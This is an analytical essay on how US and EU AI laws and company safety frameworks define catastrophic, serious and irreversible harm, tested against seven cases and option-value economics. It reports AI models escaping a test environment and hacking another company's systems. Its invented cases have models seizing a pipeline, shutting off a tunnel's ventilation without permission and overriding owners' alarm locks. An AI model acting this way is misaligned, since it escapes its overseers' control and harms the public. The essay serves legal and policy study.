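The Code's weakness is that companies can decline to sign it. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but Article 3(49) has no clause for stolen model weights. The company could argue that a theft is not a serious incident if it has not yet harmed anyone.

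In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so a company that has signed the Code would find it hard to avoid reporting a similar break-in, even if the victim could repair all the damage within a week.

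Companies may hesitate to report an incident before they know how bad it is. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note on the Commission's reporting template for these models, points out that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it easier to report a harm before anyone can be sure it is permanent.

### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test

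Some AI companies have put similar language in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for deciding which dangerous capabilities the company will track most closely:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
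4. The harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with tools available without frontier AI.
5. The harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

A risk must meet all five criteria. An irreversible harm that kills 300 people is therefore excluded because it fails the third, although it is far above SB 53's threshold.

The fifth criterion is also broader than irreversibility. OpenAI defines it as covering harms that are "immediately felt", or inevitable because no feasible measures exist to remedy them. The first alternative includes damage that people can later repair, such as when a cyberattack shuts down a national grid for three weeks. The second could cover a pathogen whose victims die weeks after its release because no treatment exists. In both cases, nobody has a good chance to step in before people are hurt, whereas irreversibility concerns what people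 can do after the harm.

OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category partly because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be "potentially irremediable". It stopped tracking persuasion, saying that the risks did not fit its criteria. Its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm and does not name the fifth criterion as the reason. But a slow change in what voters believe would probably not meet the fifth criterion either, unless nobody could correct it.

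OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's framework, from February 2025, used the same phrase, "instantaneous or irremediable". Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, instead described catastrophic risks by their scale, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches a "High" level of a tracked capability, and during development once it reaches "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company had placed at the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The announcement still relied on the framework, but the criteria may change, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said a few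 weeks earlier that the company would change the framework to reflect more capable models.

### When a company's criterion has legal force

If a company includes a test for irreversible harm in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, California could penalize the company for ignoring that test, even though the legislature never adopted one. Whether the test is enforceable in this way depends on which document the company designates as its framework under the law.

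OpenAI designated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. The framework's definition of systemic risk roughly repeats SB 53's death and dollar thresholds and has no criterion for irreversible or irremediable harm. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers the scale and probability of harm, but the document does not mention permanence.

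When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company has a reason to keep the two documents separate, because promises in the legal document expose it to penalties that promises elsewhere may not.

The two frameworks aren't completely separate. The OpenAI document says they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the older one for details of who makes decisions. A prosecutor could argue that this brings some of the older framework into the legal one. That argument is stronger for the decision-making rules, which the document specifically refers to, than for the word "irremediable". A company that publicly claimed to apply a test for irremediable harm but secretly did not might also breach SB 53's ban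 on misleading statements.

The published document is only a summary, so OpenAI's full framework for the AI Office could deal with reversibility in more detail. The EU rules have affected what the summary covers. It includes harmful manipulation, which the Code requires companies to assess, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

Even a criterion in the legal framework would be easier to remove than one in a statute. OpenAI can revise the framework as long as it publishes any material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Reporters and regulators would see the removal, but the legislature would not have to vote on it.

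### Trigger, weighing factor or description

Legislators and companies have used irreversibility in three ways. Some rules make it a trigger, meaning a condition for a duty or power. Others make it a factor that a decision-maker must consider, and others mention it only as description, with no legal effect.

| Where it appears | Role | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49), and the Code's two-day deadline | Part of a trigger for reporting | The disruption must be serious and affect critical infrastructure |
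| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Weighing factor in adding high-risk uses | An overall risk at least equal to that of uses already listed |
| Draft guidance on property and the environment | Weighing factor in deciding whether harm is serious | A judgment that the harm is serious overall |
| Code's appendix on systemic risks | Weighing factor in identifying risks | Significant impact on the EU market, spread at scale and a link to advanced capabilities |
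| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Part of a trigger in the company's own rules | Four other criteria, including severe harm; instantaneous harm also meets the fifth |
| California Report on Frontier AI Policy | Description | Not applicable |

Governor Newsom's expert group wrote the California report in the last row. The group warned that without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harms. Lawmakers used the group's work when they wrote SB 53, including its advice on transparency and incident reporting. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not use the word "irreversible", so the warning by itself does not require a developer to assess or report anything.

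## Seven cases judged under each test

Of the seven cases below, only a $1.2 billion cyberattack clearly meets the harm threshold in every American text. Cases 1 to 6 are invented, and case 7 happened in late 2026. In the invented cases, the AI is a frontier model, and its developer materially contributed to the risk and could have foreseen it, so none of those elements decides the result.

Courts apply the "serious or irreversible" test to environmental damage and combine it with a condition about scientific uncertainty. The table leaves out both limits and shows only whether the damage, or the threat of it, is serious or irreversible. The EU column shows whether an event is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and lists any other ground for reporting it, assuming EU reporting duties apply to the system involved. "Reportable" means an event doesn't meet the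 main definition but the developer must still report it.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | Serious or irreversible | EU: serious and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyberattack does $1.2 billion of damage, all repaired (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, serious | Probably not; reportable as property harm |
| 2. Cyberattack destroys the only copy of a $200 million archive (invented) | No; probably reportable | No; probably reportable | No | Yes, irreversible | No; reportable as property harm |
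| 3. Thieves copy model weights, nobody hurt (invented) | No; reportable if the risk rises | No; reportable if the risk rises | No | Probably | No; reportable under the Code of Practice |
| 4. One incident kills 40 people (invented) | Probably | No; reportable | No; reportable | Yes, both | No; reportable as a death |
| 5. Sixty incidents kill one person each (invented) | Probably | No; probably reportable | No; each death probably reportable | Yes, both | No; each death reportable |
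| 6. Engineered organism wipes out a wild plant (invented) | No | No | No | Yes, both | No; perhaps reportable as environmental harm |
| 7. Publication of the 2026 cryptographic weaknesses (real) | Probably not | No | No | Probably | No |

### Case 1 (invented): a large cyberattack, fully repaired

A company leaves a model running unsupervised. The model breaks into the control system of a gas pipeline and runs the compressors until they burn out. Nobody is hurt. The damage comes to $1.2 billion, and engineers replace every compressor within three months.

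The damage is large enough to qualify under the American texts, since it exceeds the $500 million threshold in SB 1047 and the $1 billion threshold in the others. The RAISE Act as passed doesn't mention cyberattacks, but it covers this case because deliberately wrecking a pipeline is a crime that requires intent.

The main doubt is what makes up the $1.2 billion. Suppose the compressors cost $900 million and the other $300 million is revenue the company lost while the pipeline was closed. SB 53 counts only property damage or loss, so the attack would probably fall $100 million short of its threshold. It would still be a critical harm under SB 1047, because the compressors alone cost more than $500 million. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the lost revenue might count as damage to "rights in money".

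Under the environmental test, the damage is serious because of its size. A judge could consider it less serious because it was repaired quickly, but would hardly call a $1.2 billion loss minor.

The EU result depends on whether a three-month repair can count as irreversible. The Commission's draft guidance includes the replacement of specialized equipment that is not readily available, so large compressors might qualify, even though such a repair isn't irreversible in ordinary speech. The company has two days to report the attack if they qualify, and otherwise 15 days to report serious harm to property.

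OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which showed that an unplanned attack of this general kind is possible. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). SB 53 has no category for break-ins as such, so a developer might not have to report one like this to California.

### Case 2 (invented): the only copy of an archive

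A similar attack wipes the servers of a language archive that has no backup. The archive held the only recordings of 30 languages that nobody speaks any more, and its insurer had valued it at $200 million.

This loss falls far below the American dollar thresholds. SB 1047's catch-all clause doesn't cover it either, because the clause applies to grave harms to "public safety and security", and losing the recordings makes nobody less safe. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, the developer would probably still have had to report the attack, since a model that breaks into computers on its own initiative might do something worse next time. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report it only if the model also deceived the developer.

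The valuation is open to dispute because nobody buys or sells archives like this one. A linguist might say that recording a comparable collection of living languages would cost $1.5 billion, which would put the loss above every threshold. The insurer would reply that the archive never agreed to insure its holdings for that much. SB 53 has no rule for valuing something unique, so the result could depend on which expert a court believed.

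The loss meets the "serious or irreversible" test because the speakers are dead and nobody can record them again. If a court reads "or" literally, the loss does not also have to be serious. If a student had copied half the recordings to a laptop, only the loss of the other half would be irreversible.

Losing the recordings does not stop any essential service, so the EU's infrastructure clause doesn't apply. The company would instead have to report the loss as serious harm to property, since permanence and historical significance both count under the draft guidance. If the attack had wiped a country's only register of births and marriages, the infrastructure clause and its two-day deadline might well apply, because the draft lists civil registries among the essential records whose loss can be irreversible.

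### Case 3 (invented): stolen model weights

Thieves break into a developer's servers and copy the weights of its best model. The police arrest one of them a week later and seize a hard drive, but nobody knows how many other copies exist. So far nobody has been hurt.

Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That would be easy to show for a model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, but harder if anyone could already download an equally capable model.

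Under California's SB 53, the theft is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or bodily injury. The law requires a 24-hour emergency warning only for critical safety incidents. A developer who learned that the thieves planned to use the model in an attack the next day would therefore have no duty under this rule to warn anyone beforehand, although other laws might require it.

SB 53 may protect an employee who discloses something the company has no duty to report. Its whistleblower protection can extend to dangers from the way a developer stores its models, so a safety employee could argue that it covers disclosing a theft that the company has kept quiet.

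Copying the weights is irreversible in practice because nobody can prove that every copy is gone, and the developer can't switch off or repair a model on someone else's computer. The copying may not count as damage, though, because the company has lost a secret but the public has not yet lost anything. The environmental test also covers threats, so a court could consider what the thieves might do with the copies. If equally capable models are freely available in two years, the theft will still be irreversible but will matter much less.

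In the EU, the developer clearly has to report the theft only if it has signed the Code of Practice.

### Case 4 (invented): forty deaths in a tunnel

A road agency uses a model to schedule maintenance. To save electricity, the model takes over a tunnel's ventilation system without permission and shuts it down. Fumes kill 40 people. Nobody else is seriously injured, and the tunnel reopens the next day.

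The result depends on the number of deaths, which is 60 below the threshold in the RAISE Act as passed and 11 below the lowest number that satisfies SB 53. Both also count serious injuries, so the same event would meet SB 53's threshold if 11 survivors were seriously injured.

SB 1047 does not define "mass casualties", so it is unclear whether 40 deaths would have qualified. Most people would probably say they do. The bill's alternative threshold of $500 million in damage supports that reading, because 40 deaths are equivalent to $548 million at the official federal value of $13.7 million a life. A court would not have had to make that comparison, but it is a better guide than anything in the bill's definitions.

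The result under SB 53 can also differ before and after the accident. If 300 people are usually in the tunnel at rush hour, shutting off the air risked far more than 50 deaths, even though the model happened to do it on a quiet Sunday. A developer assessing the danger beforehand should have treated it as a catastrophic risk. Afterwards, the developer must in any case report the deaths, because they resulted from the agency losing control of the model.

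The deaths are both serious and irreversible, but one death is as irreversible as 40. A court therefore cannot use irreversibility to distinguish a fatal accident from a disaster, and has to rely on "serious" instead.

In the EU, any death requires a report, normally within 10 days. The infrastructure clause does not apply because the tunnel reopened quickly.

### Case 5 (invented): sixty deaths, one at a time

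Sixty households use copies of the same model to run their homes. Because of a flaw in the model's training, each copy wrongly classifies the carbon monoxide alarm as faulty, bypasses a lock the owner set, and turns the alarm off. One person dies in each house over one winter.

The 60 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, and each copy evaded its user's control, so the result depends on whether the deaths arose from a single incident. A prosecutor could argue that the flawed training was that incident. The statute's wording makes this argument difficult, because the incident must involve the model doing one of the listed things, and the developer does the training.

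The prosecutor would have a much stronger argument if one copy of the model had controlled all 60 homes from a data center and turned off every alarm with one command. The number of deaths would be the same, so the legal result could depend on how the company had arranged its computers.

SB 1047 had no single-incident rule for this kind of conduct, and 60 deaths would have been at least as likely as 40 to count as mass casualties. According to the New York State Senate text, the definition in the RAISE Act as passed also allowed separate incidents to be added together, but its threshold was 100 people.

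Under SB 53, the developer probably has to report each death as a loss of control that killed someone, though the law doesn't define loss of control. California might therefore receive 60 reports of harm that the law doesn't class as catastrophic, and an official who read them all could spot the common cause.

This works only if the developer hears about the deaths, since the 15 days start when it discovers an incident. A coroner who finds a disabled alarm in one house may have no reason to contact an AI company. The public would also learn little from the state's yearly reports on critical safety incidents, which begin in 2027, because they can include only anonymized, aggregated information.

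Under the environmental test, the deaths are serious and irreversible, and a court can consider the cumulative effect of repeated events. In the EU, each death is reportable, so a regulator there has the same chance to notice the pattern as one in California.

### Case 6 (invented): the loss of a wild plant

A farm supplier uses a model to design a fungus that kills a common weed. The fungus also attacks a wild lily that grows in only one valley, and within two years the lily is extinct. Nobody is hurt, and nobody had ever sold or used the plant.

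The American texts all exclude this loss because it involves no casualties and almost no money. A conservation group might have spent $2 million trying to save the lily, but that is far below every threshold. The clauses on biological weapons don't cover the loss either, because even if the supplier had designed the fungus as a weapon against a rival's crops, the lily's extinction would not add to the casualties or property damage.

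Lawmakers wrote the "serious or irreversible" test with losses like this in mind, and extinction is both serious and irreversible. If a seed bank had kept the lily's seeds, it would be less clear that the loss was irreversible. Botanists could grow the plant in a greenhouse but could not return it to the valley while the fungus was still there. The loss would therefore be reversible only if the aim was to save the species rather than the wild population.

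In the EU, the extinction could count as serious harm to the environment. But the AI Act covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and this model did what the supplier asked, so the developer could argue that nothing had gone wrong with it. A regulator would probably answer that "incident" must cover more than malfunctions, or the Act would not include both words.

### Case 7 (real): the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

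Cryptography uses mathematical methods to keep data private and show who sent it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

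Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

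If the companies published a working method of attack, they could not withdraw it. But part of the damage would be repairable, because organizations can replace a weak cipher with a better one. The statement recommends post-quantum cryptography, a group of newer methods that do not share these weaknesses and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027.

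Others will take longer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that federal agencies have until 2035 to complete the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life, so the owner may have to buy new hardware. That makes the change slow and expensive, but still possible.

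A better cipher can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. For example, a foreign spy agency might have recorded an encrypted email between a hospital and a patient in 2025. If the hospital adopts a better cipher next month, its new emails will be safe, but the agency's copy will still use the old cipher. Once the agency can read that copy, nobody can make the email secret again. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

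This matters more the longer a secret stays sensitive. A stolen card number is worthless after the card expires, but the name of an informant or the result of a genetic test can do harm decades later.

The strongest objection to blaming publication for this loss is that someone else may find the same weaknesses. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, publication would make the loss happen sooner and let less skilled attackers cause it. A delay of a few years would still be valuable, because some recorded secrets would no longer be sensitive and more organizations would have stopped using the weak ciphers.

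Now suppose the companies had published the method and criminals had used it to steal $5 billion from banks. The thefts would easily meet the dollar thresholds, but humans would have carried them out, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act as passed covers a model's help with a cyberattack. SB 1047 comes closer because it covered models that provide "precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure. The result under that bill might have depended on whether the model or the people working with it wrote up the method.

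Publication could reduce a developer's exposure under SB 53, which has an exclusion for public information. If a chatbot explained the attack to a criminal after it had appeared in a research paper, the developer could argue that the chatbot was only repeating public information. A prosecutor might answer that the attack in the paper originally came from an AI model.

The permanent exposure of intercepted messages would probably meet the "serious or irreversible" test. The size of the threat is in doubt, and nobody outside a small group can judge it while the details are secret. The EU's infrastructure clause would not apply, because reading old messages doesn't disrupt infrastructure.

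The companies restricted the findings while consulting the government, and none of these harm thresholds was the reason for the secrecy. According to VandeHei, the government had asked the labs to pause this line of work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

### Why the PHP flaws were different

AI companies publish some of their cryptographic discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there were presumably no intercepted messages to expose.

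On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that AI had found (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Once a website's owner installs the fix, a published description of the flaws no longer helps anyone break into that site, so it is reasonable to keep such a flaw secret until a fix is ready and then publish the details. Even a short wait for a fix can be dangerous. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out.

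If attackers had stolen private data in those four days, the loss would have been as permanent as the exposure of an old email, but they had to break in before the owner installed the fix. A spy agency that already has a recording can wait for a method of reading it, however quickly everyone else changes ciphers. A few days of secrecy followed by prompt updates can therefore prevent most of the harm in the PHP case, while for intercepted messages the secrecy has to last until their contents no longer matter.

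### What each kind of test catches

Only the numerical thresholds predictably cover very large losses that people can repair. A law that covered only irreversible harm would not cover the pipeline attack in case 1, because the company could buy new compressors. The environmental test covers the attack through the word "serious", but a developer can't know in advance how large a loss has to be to count as serious.

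Only the irreversibility test covers permanent losses that involve few people and little money, such as the archive, the lily and the secrecy of intercepted messages. Lowering the dollar threshold to $100 million would cover the archive, but no dollar threshold would cover a plant without a price. A lower threshold also would not cover thefts by human criminals using a published method, because SB 53 excludes those for a reason other than the size of the loss.

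A law concerned with the largest disasters needs a minimum number of deaths to separate them from single fatal accidents. The 60 deaths in case 5 would meet that minimum if the law allowed incidents with a common cause to be counted together.

The theft of model weights doesn't clearly belong to either group. It falls below the numerical thresholds because nobody has been hurt yet, and it meets the irreversibility test only if losing control of the copies counts as damage or a threat of damage. SB 1047, the RAISE Act as passed and the EU's Code of Practice avoid this difficulty by listing theft as an event to report.

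Both kinds of test miss repairable losses that fall below the thresholds or that the thresholds don't count. If the attack in case 1 had done $900 million of damage, it would have been neither catastrophic under SB 53 nor irreversible. The same is probably true of a cyberattack that closes a port but breaks nothing, however much business the shippers lose.

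## Whether irreversible harm deserves its own trigger

Economists have an argument for treating irreversible harm differently from repairable harm, even when the two are equally large and equally likely. If a company can withdraw a product, it can act on evidence of harm that emerges after release. If it can't, that evidence comes too late to act on, and it might have been better to wait for it before releasing the product.

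### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave this argument its classic form. They imagined a choice between keeping a redwood forest for hikers and opening it to loggers, when nobody yet knows what either use will be worth. Because logging can be postponed but not undone, an estimate of its benefits should subtract the value of the choice it destroys. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until they know more. The OECD uses a narrower term, "quasi-option value", for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

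Suppose a company can release a product now or in a year, and the product will be obsolete in two years. It earns $10 million a year. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $60 million of damage a year. At the end of the first year, everyone learns whether it is harmful.

Before anyone knows whether the product is safe, a year of release has an expected value of 10 minus a tenth of 60, or 4. Once this is known, a company that still has a choice sells the product only if it is safe, so the second year has an expected value of 90 percent of 10, or 9.

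| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with the ability to withdraw | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait a year, then release only if safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Waiting is $4 million worse than releasing the product if the company can withdraw it, and $1 million better if it can't. An analyst who compared only the expected benefits and costs of release would approve release even in the second case. The chance of harm and the yearly damage are the same in every row, so a threshold based only on those two figures can't identify the case in which the company should wait.

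The margin is small enough that if the chance of harm were 9 percent instead of 10, the irreversible release would be the better choice, by 9.2 to 9.1. The example shows that irreversibility can change the right decision, but not that it usually does.

The ability to withdraw a release is worth 5 here, the difference between 13 and 8. If the company could get that ability for 3, a reversible release would be worth 10, which is better than waiting. An AI developer can often get a similar ability by running a model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. Option value therefore supports reversible releases as much as it supports delay.

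### How much a delay has to teach

So far the company has been certain to learn the truth by waiting. Suppose instead that waiting reveals the truth only with probability q. If it does, the second year is worth 9. If it doesn't, the company releases the product anyway and the year is worth 4. Waiting is then worth:

9q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 5q

This is more than 8 only if q is greater than 0.8. A delay with an even chance of settling the question is worth 6.5, so the company should go ahead. On these figures, a regulator who wants to delay a product needs more than a general call for further research; it needs a test that is very likely to settle the question.

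However, the figure of 0.8 depends heavily on the two-year horizon. If the product stayed in use for 10 years, with the same yearly figures and no discount for later years, an irreversible release would be worth 10 × 4 = 40. Waiting a year would be worth 9 × (4 + 5q), or 36 + 45q, which is more than 40 once q exceeds about 0.09. The longer the damage would last, the lower q can be and still justify a delay. This is a good reason for a legal test to consider duration, which the death and dollar thresholds leave out.

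### Risks that only use reveals

Some dangers don't appear until people use a product. A side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000, and a developer may not foresee how customers will use its chatbot. If a year of laboratory testing provides no information, q is zero and waiting is worth 4, half as much as releasing at once.

The usual answer is to release the product to a few people first. Suppose the company sells to a tenth of its customers, and this is enough to show whether the product is safe. It makes 0.4 in the first year. In the second year it expects 9 from full release if the product is safe, minus 0.5 for the chance of continuing harm to customers it can't take the product back from. The total is 8.9, nearly as good as waiting for a perfect test.

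Staged release works only if the harm stays in proportion to the size of the release. A fungus that spreads by itself doesn't stay in the trial field, and a model's published weights can be copied a million times. A small release of either is in effect a full release, so they have to be studied in a sealed greenhouse or on a guarded server. Staging can also miss dangers that appear only at scale. For example, a million AI trading agents might crash a market even if a thousand behaved well.

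The objection is therefore enough to reject a general rule of waiting, and it supports staged release for most products. It is weakest for things that spread or that anyone can copy, whose release is also the hardest to reverse.

### When delay does permanent harm

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If an AI model could help chemists find a new heart drug, and a safety rule delays its release by a year, 500 patients might die who would otherwise have lived.

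The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point about environmental policy in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), writing that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which have their own lasting dangers. It also can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Fisher himself conceded that, for climate change, the theory doesn't show in the abstract whether to spend sooner or later. American courts have met the same difficulty. In one of Sunstein's examples, an order closing a logging road would have kept crews from removing diseased trees, and the infection could have spread through national forests.

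*Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) gives a neater example. If the last tigers on earth are about to kill the last antelopes, and the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers, one species will die out whatever anyone does. Irreversibility gives no reason to choose one over the other, so a decision-maker would have to decide on some other basis, such as which species matters more to the rest of the ecosystem.

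The heart drug is a serious objection, but it differs somewhat from the case of the tigers and antelopes. One year's patients die because of the delay, and the deaths stop when the delay ends. A release that nobody can recall may keep doing harm in every later year. In the 10-year version of the example, that difference is why even a modest chance of learning something justifies waiting. The difference disappears if the delay never ends, for instance because an official is never satisfied with the evidence.

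Sunstein points out that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. For example, genetically engineered crops may benefit poor countries most, while the officials who want more time to study the crops may live in rich ones.

Unlike an automatic ban on irreversible steps, a rule requiring someone to compare the permanent losses on each side would take all these drawbacks into account.

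### Irreversible harm and catastrophic harm as separate reasons

Sunstein had earlier proposed two precautionary principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst cases. One reason is that people tend not to appreciate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Another is that nobody can estimate the probability of some disasters.

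The catastrophic and irreversible harm principles overlap, but neither contains the other. A cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage, all repaired within a year, is catastrophic but reversible. The extinction of one wild plant is irreversible, though few people would call it a catastrophe. SB 53 and the laws that copied it have adopted something like the catastrophic principle but nothing like the irreversible one. Their version of the catastrophic principle is partial, because a risk must be foreseeable and material to count.

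Sunstein says that an irreversible change justifies strong precautions only if it is also for the worse and reasonably large. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but governments take no precautions against it. On one reading he considers, irreversibility is just an aspect of seriousness. Pollution that kills 200 people, for example, is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill. If that were all irreversibility meant, a legislature could simply set lower thresholds for longer-lasting harms.

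Sunstein thinks "irreversible" does more than this, and he finds two senses in it. One is option value, and the other concerns goods that differ in kind from money and from each other. If elephants went extinct, no payment would replace what people had lost, even if an economist could work out what they would have paid to save them. He adds that such goods aren't infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to save a species.

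The two senses of irreversibility call for different laws, and the cases in the previous section divide between them. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible mainly in the first sense, because the developer gives up the power to respond to whatever it learns next. The loss of the archive of extinct languages is irreversible in the second sense. Everybody knows what was lost, so waiting would not have produced useful information. The first sense, option value, supports a duty that applies before a company takes an irreversible step, such as a duty to test first or to release in stages. The second supports counting a unique loss separately from its price, but Sunstein admits that it recommends no particular policy. A statute that treated the two alike might order a delay that could not produce any new information.

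### American law that already looks ahead

A duty based on option value would have a precedent in federal law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources before they start a project that needs an environmental impact statement. Much like SB 53, the act makes an organization study a danger and publish the results, but it doesn't forbid the commitment.

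Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1989 that the study has to come early because people have an instinct not to tear down what they have built. He thought a report that arrived when the road was half finished was unlikely to change anything. A company that has spent $2 billion training a model will probably be just as reluctant to shelve it.

Courts also consider permanence when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which preserves the situation until trial. A judge normally issues one only if the person asking for it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, treats this as another way of giving something up to keep options open while information comes in. But irreparable harm alone doesn't justify an injunction. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that judges may not presume such harm whenever someone breaks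 an environmental law, and must weigh the harms on both sides. In the same decision, the Court said that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom remedy it.

San Francisco, home to several AI developers, already applies the Rio test to harm to people as well as to the environment, at least in its own decisions. Its precautionary ordinance, which Sunstein quotes, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage "to people or nature".

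### Every loss is irreversible in some sense

Sunstein warns that, taken literally, irreversibility covers everything, because time runs in only one direction. A trigger that applies to every event would be useless. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is lost for good. If an oil company has to wait five years to drill in Alaska, the oil will not be available in the years when people would have used it. An AI company could make the same argument about a release delayed from March to April.

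In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he asks what it applies to and whether it only describes the world or also evaluates it. In the thermodynamic sense, mixing milk into coffee is irreversible whether or not anyone thinks it is bad. When a doctor calls nerve damage irreversible, the doctor is comparing the patient with a healthy body, so the word includes a view of how the patient ought to be. In economics the word often applies to spending, such as the cost of a machine that makes only one product and has no resale value.

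The tennis example depends on something close to the physical sense of irreversibility. Legislators who write "irreversible damage" into a statute instead mean damage measured against some condition worth returning to, as in medicine, and the statute has to identify that condition. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann likewise argues in *Irreversible Loss* (2022) that a sensible conception of irreversibility is not empty. He also gives reasons unrelated to option value for avoiding some permanent losses: people care about some things surviving them, and the living may owe something to later generations.

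Pols and Romijn have a definition specific enough to test. They call a change irreversible for a particular party if it meets three conditions:

- its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer;
- the party can't undo them and can't acquire the means to;
- it destroys something the party has reason to consider impossible to substitute, or creates something with no functional equivalent.

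The tennis afternoon fails this test, because Jones can work tomorrow. So does the delayed release, unless the month was somehow unlike any other.

The words "for a particular party" are useful but troublesome, because the same harm can be permanent for one party and not for another. Tanzania's government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on farmland. The leases were long contracts for the country but permanent for the farmers on the land. A legislature would have to choose which party counts. If any individual qualifies, an AI system that wrongly delays one man's visa until after his mother's death has done irreversible harm, and the trigger covers a huge number of ordinary injuries. If only humanity as a whole qualifies, the trigger covers little beyond extinctions and the death of languages.

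Legislatures can't rely on environmental scientists to define "irreversible", because many of them don't define it either. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 articles in which the concept was important to the research and found that about three quarters had no explicit definition. Some scientists meant that a change could never be reversed, as with the extinction of a species. Others meant only that nobody could reverse it within a certain period, and the periods varied enormously. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If a statute says "irreversible" without naming a period, experts can disagree in good faith about whether damage to a poisoned lake qualifies.

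### Whether a floor of seriousness solves the problem

The simplest reply is to require that an irreversible harm also be serious. That would exclude the wisdom tooth and the lost photograph, and Sunstein's own qualifications tend to support it.

But a minimum loss requirement doesn't exclude the oil field case. If the delay keeps $5 billion worth of oil off the market for five years, the loss is large and the lost time can't be recovered. Every event is permanent in that sense, and a minimum loss can't separate this from the permanence that matters, so a trigger also needs something like Pols and Romijn's condition about substitutes. Oil that arrives in 2035 can substitute for oil that arrives in 2030, though the owner may have lost some interest on the money.

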